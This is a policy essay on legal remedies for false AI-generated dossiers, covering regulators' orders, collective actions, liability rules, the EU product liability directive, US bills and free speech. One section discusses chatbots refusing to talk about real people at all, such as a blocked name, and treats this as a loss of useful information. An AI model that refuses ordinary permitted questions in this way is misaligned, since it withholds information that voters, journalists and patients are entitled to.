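A regulator can change a company's whole process with one order. The US Federal Trade Commission did so in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly matched thousands of customers with suspected shoplifters. The order banned the company from using such systems for surveillance for five years. If it used one later, it would have to notify people in the database and people against whom staff acted on a match. The system confused people by their faces, much as a dossier service can confuse people by their names, and nearly every term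 of the order would suit such a service.

Fines are the other tool. The Austrian postal company that guessed people's politics also received a €16 million fine. According to the law firm CMS, a court has upheld it, but the decision isn't final, and fines in Austria generally exceed the damages courts award. The fine goes to the state, not to the people described.

An order also works only if companies obey it. noyb, which filed the complaint in March 2021, says that CRIF and the address publisher AZ Direct refused to follow the Austrian authority's decisions about limiting the use of data, even after an administrative court had confirmed them.

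### Collective actions

People rarely sue alone over a small loss, but a lawsuit can be worthwhile when it combines a hundred thousand such claims. American class actions work this way, and Europe is beginning to allow similar suits. A 2020 EU directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. As late as mid-2024, Austria had seen no significant collective lawsuit over data protection, which Reysner (2024), in *Country Report*, attributes largely to obstacles in Austrian law. The privacy group noyb gained approval to bring such suits in Austria and Ireland that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Privacy Watchdog Noyb Primed to Pursue US-Style Class Actions* (2024).

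noyb filed its case against CRIF on 9 June 2026 (MLex's *Credit agency CRIF faces Noyb legal action over Austrian ‘shadow registry’* (2026) gives the date). It has two parts. The first is an injunction to stop the practices for everyone in future, including people who have never heard of CRIF. The second, which noyb has yet to bring, is a claim for damages that each person has to join individually. noyb expects about €500 for each participant and will deduct a fee of €39 only if it wins. If 100,000 people joined and won, CRIF would owe €50 million, three times the postal company's fine. noyb expects a long fight, with several rounds over whether the damages action is admissible at all.

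The injunction is the better model for dossiers because it doesn't depend on who signs up. The damages claim, like every complaint, has the weakness that people must know they are affected.

Collective actions work best when a company treated everyone the same way, as CRIF allegedly did by collecting everybody's data unlawfully. Errors in dossiers differ from person to person, so a court would have to examine one applicant's invented conviction separately from another's wrong employer. A group of applicants would do better to challenge a shared cause, such as matching articles by name alone or failing to send notices.

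### Complaints in bulk

Organisations can also file many complaints with data protection authorities, and a recent decision makes this easier. The organisation noyb used software to find websites with doubtful cookie banners and filed hundreds of similar complaints on behalf of volunteers. The Belgian authority called one of them, against the broadcaster VRT, an abuse of rights, but the EDPB (2026) overruled the authority in Binding Decision 1/2026.

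The Board found no abuse, although it accepted that noyb had organised the project, picked its targets by fixed criteria and used automated tools. An authority that alleges abuse must prove that the complaint defeats the purpose of the rules and that the complainant meant to gain an undue advantage. The volunteer had given noyb a valid mandate, and nobody showed that either sought money. The Board also noted that a complainant may need technical help, because evidence of what a website did exists only if someone records it during the visit.

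That last point applies even more strongly to chatbots, whose answers vary from one query to the next. An organisation could ask a chatbot about a thousand consenting people, log every answer, and file a complaint for each person about whom the chatbot made a serious error. The authority would receive a measured error rate along with the complaints.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald warns that any campaign group can now copy the method, and that businesses will find it harder to resist mass complaints. The concern is fair, since an authority with a fixed staff could spend its year on complaints chosen by one organisation. But the Board tied its decision to the facts of the case, and volunteers who provoke errors to seek compensation would have a weaker claim. In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in *Brillen Rottler* that even a formally correct access request can be abusive if its purpose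 is to create a claim for damages.

The route is also slow. The volunteer complained about VRT in August 2021, and nearly five years later the Board had decided only that the complaint must be examined.

### What each liability rule encourages

Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under liability after notice, which Eugene Volokh proposed for false statements by AI systems, it pays only if it leaves an error in place after someone reports it. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its errors cause no matter how careful it was.

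If each false claim in the million dossiers does $50 of harm on average, with most doing none and a few causing someone to lose a job, the total harm is $10 million. A check that costs $2 per dossier, or $2 million in total, would catch 60% of the false claims and prevent $6 million of harm, so society gains if the company buys it. The table shows the company's total cost, assuming it promptly corrects every error people report.

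| Rule | Everyone harmed claims: no check | Everyone harmed claims: check | 2% claim: no check | 2% claim: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $6 million | $2 million | $120,000 | $2 million |
| Liability after notice | About $0 | $2 million | About $0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $6 million | $200,000 | $2.08 million |

If everyone harmed brings a claim, negligence and strict liability both lead the company to buy the check. Negligence leaves the remaining harm with the people described, while strict liability makes the company bear it, which also gives the company a reason to produce fewer dossiers and keep looking for better checks. Negligence is also harder for claimants to use in practice, because they have to show what a careful company would have done, as Mark Walters failed to do against OpenAI.

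If only 2% claim compensation, the company skips the check under every liability rule. Even strict liability, in principle the harshest rule, costs it only $200,000, while the check costs $2 million. The share of people who find out about errors therefore matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

Liability after notice also rewards a company for not telling people about their dossiers, because anyone it tells may report an error and so put the company on notice. This incentive matters less where another law requires the company to notify people. The rule works well when an error comes back after a complaint, as in the cases of Starbuck and Keene, because the company already knows about it.

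Lawmakers can make up for lawsuits that are never brought by raising the damages in each successful one. In the example, the check prevents 120,000 false statements, of which 2%, or 2,400, would have led to a lawsuit. The check pays for itself if each lawsuit would have cost the company more than about $830. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's damages for wilful violations reach that level only near the top of their range. A small service can also go bankrupt before it pays anyone, which is a reason to require checks as well as allowing damages.

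### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. Its text, as published by the Council of the EU, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

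Article 6 doesn't include harm to reputation in its list of damage. The preamble adds that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who loses a job over an invented conviction has therefore suffered the kind of loss that these provisions leave out.

The directive leaves one narrow route for a claim, because it covers personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Someone who became clinically depressed after a chatbot called them a murderer could argue that the software caused the illness, and claim treatment costs and lost income. The provider would answer that the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of digital files. The claimant would reply that the defect lies in the program that wrote the text. Courts will have to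 settle this, but the claimant's argument is reasonable, because the preamble's examples are media files and e-books, which don't generate their own content.

The directive does not change the GDPR or national liability law, so the doctor in Aachen could sue in the same way next year.

### Bills in the US Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, goes further on reputation than any other American proposal. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous, even if they weren't careless. Individuals, groups and attorneys general could sue in federal court for damages and for orders to change the product, and terms of use couldn't take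 those rights away.

It would let Dana Weber prove her case by the ordinary standard, more likely than not, while Ohio's defamation law requires clear and convincing evidence of negligence. She would also have four years to sue instead of one. To claim defective design, she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and matching articles by age as well as name is an obvious candidate.

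The sponsors' statement on the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, mainly concerns children harmed by chatbots rather than people described in dossiers. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as a referral to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, and the bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Reason magazine's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

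| Proposal | What it would do | Use to someone in a false dossier |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Product liability for AI, including reputational injury | Direct |
| Trump America AI Act, draft (March 2026) | Similar liability, and repeal of Section 230 after two years | Direct |
| CLAIM Act, draft (October 2026) | Easier lawsuits by third parties against AI developers | Possible |
| Bill on hacking by AI agents (October 2026) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents | None |
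| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | A duty of care that the commerce secretary could enforce | Little |

Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the act's liability rules would cover reputational injury, and high-risk systems would need yearly independent audits for bias against political affiliations. Those audits would examine how a system treats people of different parties without checking whether it had assigned them to the right party.

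Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act addresses harm caused by AI agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An agent that researches job applicants might qualify, depending on how the final text defines harm. The hacking bill comes from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The negotiators' draft concerns catastrophic risks, and regulators are unlikely to count a wrong biography as one. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could have removed state protections without replacing them.

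None of these proposals has become law. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a centrist think tank, opposes letting private lawyers enforce AI rules and notes that state officials can already act against unfair or deceptive uses of AI. Public enforcement is more selective than private lawsuits, and class actions can enrich lawyers more than their clients. But few people see the dossiers about them, and an attorney general's office that receives few complaints has little reason to open a case.

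### Free speech

Strict liability for reputational harm would probably run into the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz* that states can't hold a publisher liable for defamation unless it was at fault, and Congress has no more power over speech than the states do. The AI LEAD Act includes a finding that its rules don't implicate expressive speech, but that finding doesn't bind courts. Limits on use could also raise First Amendment problems. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using data on what doctors prescribed, and it treated the sale of information as speech.

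The objection is much weaker against rules about procedure. The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposed such rules on background checks long before language models existed, and it is still in force. In *Greenmoss*, the Court also gave less protection to a confidential credit report than to public debate. Legislators who want courts to uphold their rules should therefore require sources, notices and identity checks for dossiers sold for use in decisions, and apply a fault standard to liability for what a chatbot tells the public about a senator.

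### Refusing to discuss real people

A company that faces heavy liability may stop its chatbot from talking about anyone. The block on the name David Mayer was a small-scale example of such a refusal. Voters, journalists and patients looking for a surgeon would all lose useful information, and powerful people would benefit most.

Providers can refuse some requests about people without refusing them all. When Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked for "someone's home address", Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all declined, and they evidently didn't need a blanket ban on discussing people to do so. This was an easy test because the request named nobody, and Gemini and ChatGPT went on to describe where such addresses can be found. The technology site Futurism had found that Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least ten of 33 people who weren't public figures. Still, a provider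 can decline to make accusations against private people without a matched source and keep answering questions about how a minister voted. Liability that depends on care would encourage this if it counted such a policy as care. Strict liability wouldn't, because the provider would always risk damages by answering and could avoid them by refusing.

### More data to tell namesakes apart

Separating two people called Dana Weber takes more information about both of them. But the GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need, and the details that prevent a mix-up can help a stalker. Sherman points out that people searching data brokers' sites often need only a name and an approximate age to pick the right "Jane Doe". Demanding perfect matching ultimately leads to a database like CRIF's, with the birth date and address of nearly everyone.

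A name, birth year and city can be enough to distinguish someone from others with the same name, without a street address or identity number. Suppose 400 other people in a country share someone's name, with birth years spread evenly over 60 years. About seven of them will also share the person's birth year. If the person's city has 1% of the population, adding the city leaves an average of 0.07, so there is about one chance in 15 that anyone else matches.

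The service doesn't need to keep these details either. The recruiter already has a CV with the applicant's city and work history, and can send those details with the order. The service can then compare them with each article, discard the articles that don't match, and delete the details once it has delivered the report. If an article gives neither an age nor a place, the service should leave it out of the profile, even though this will sometimes benefit an applicant who really did belong to the extremist group.
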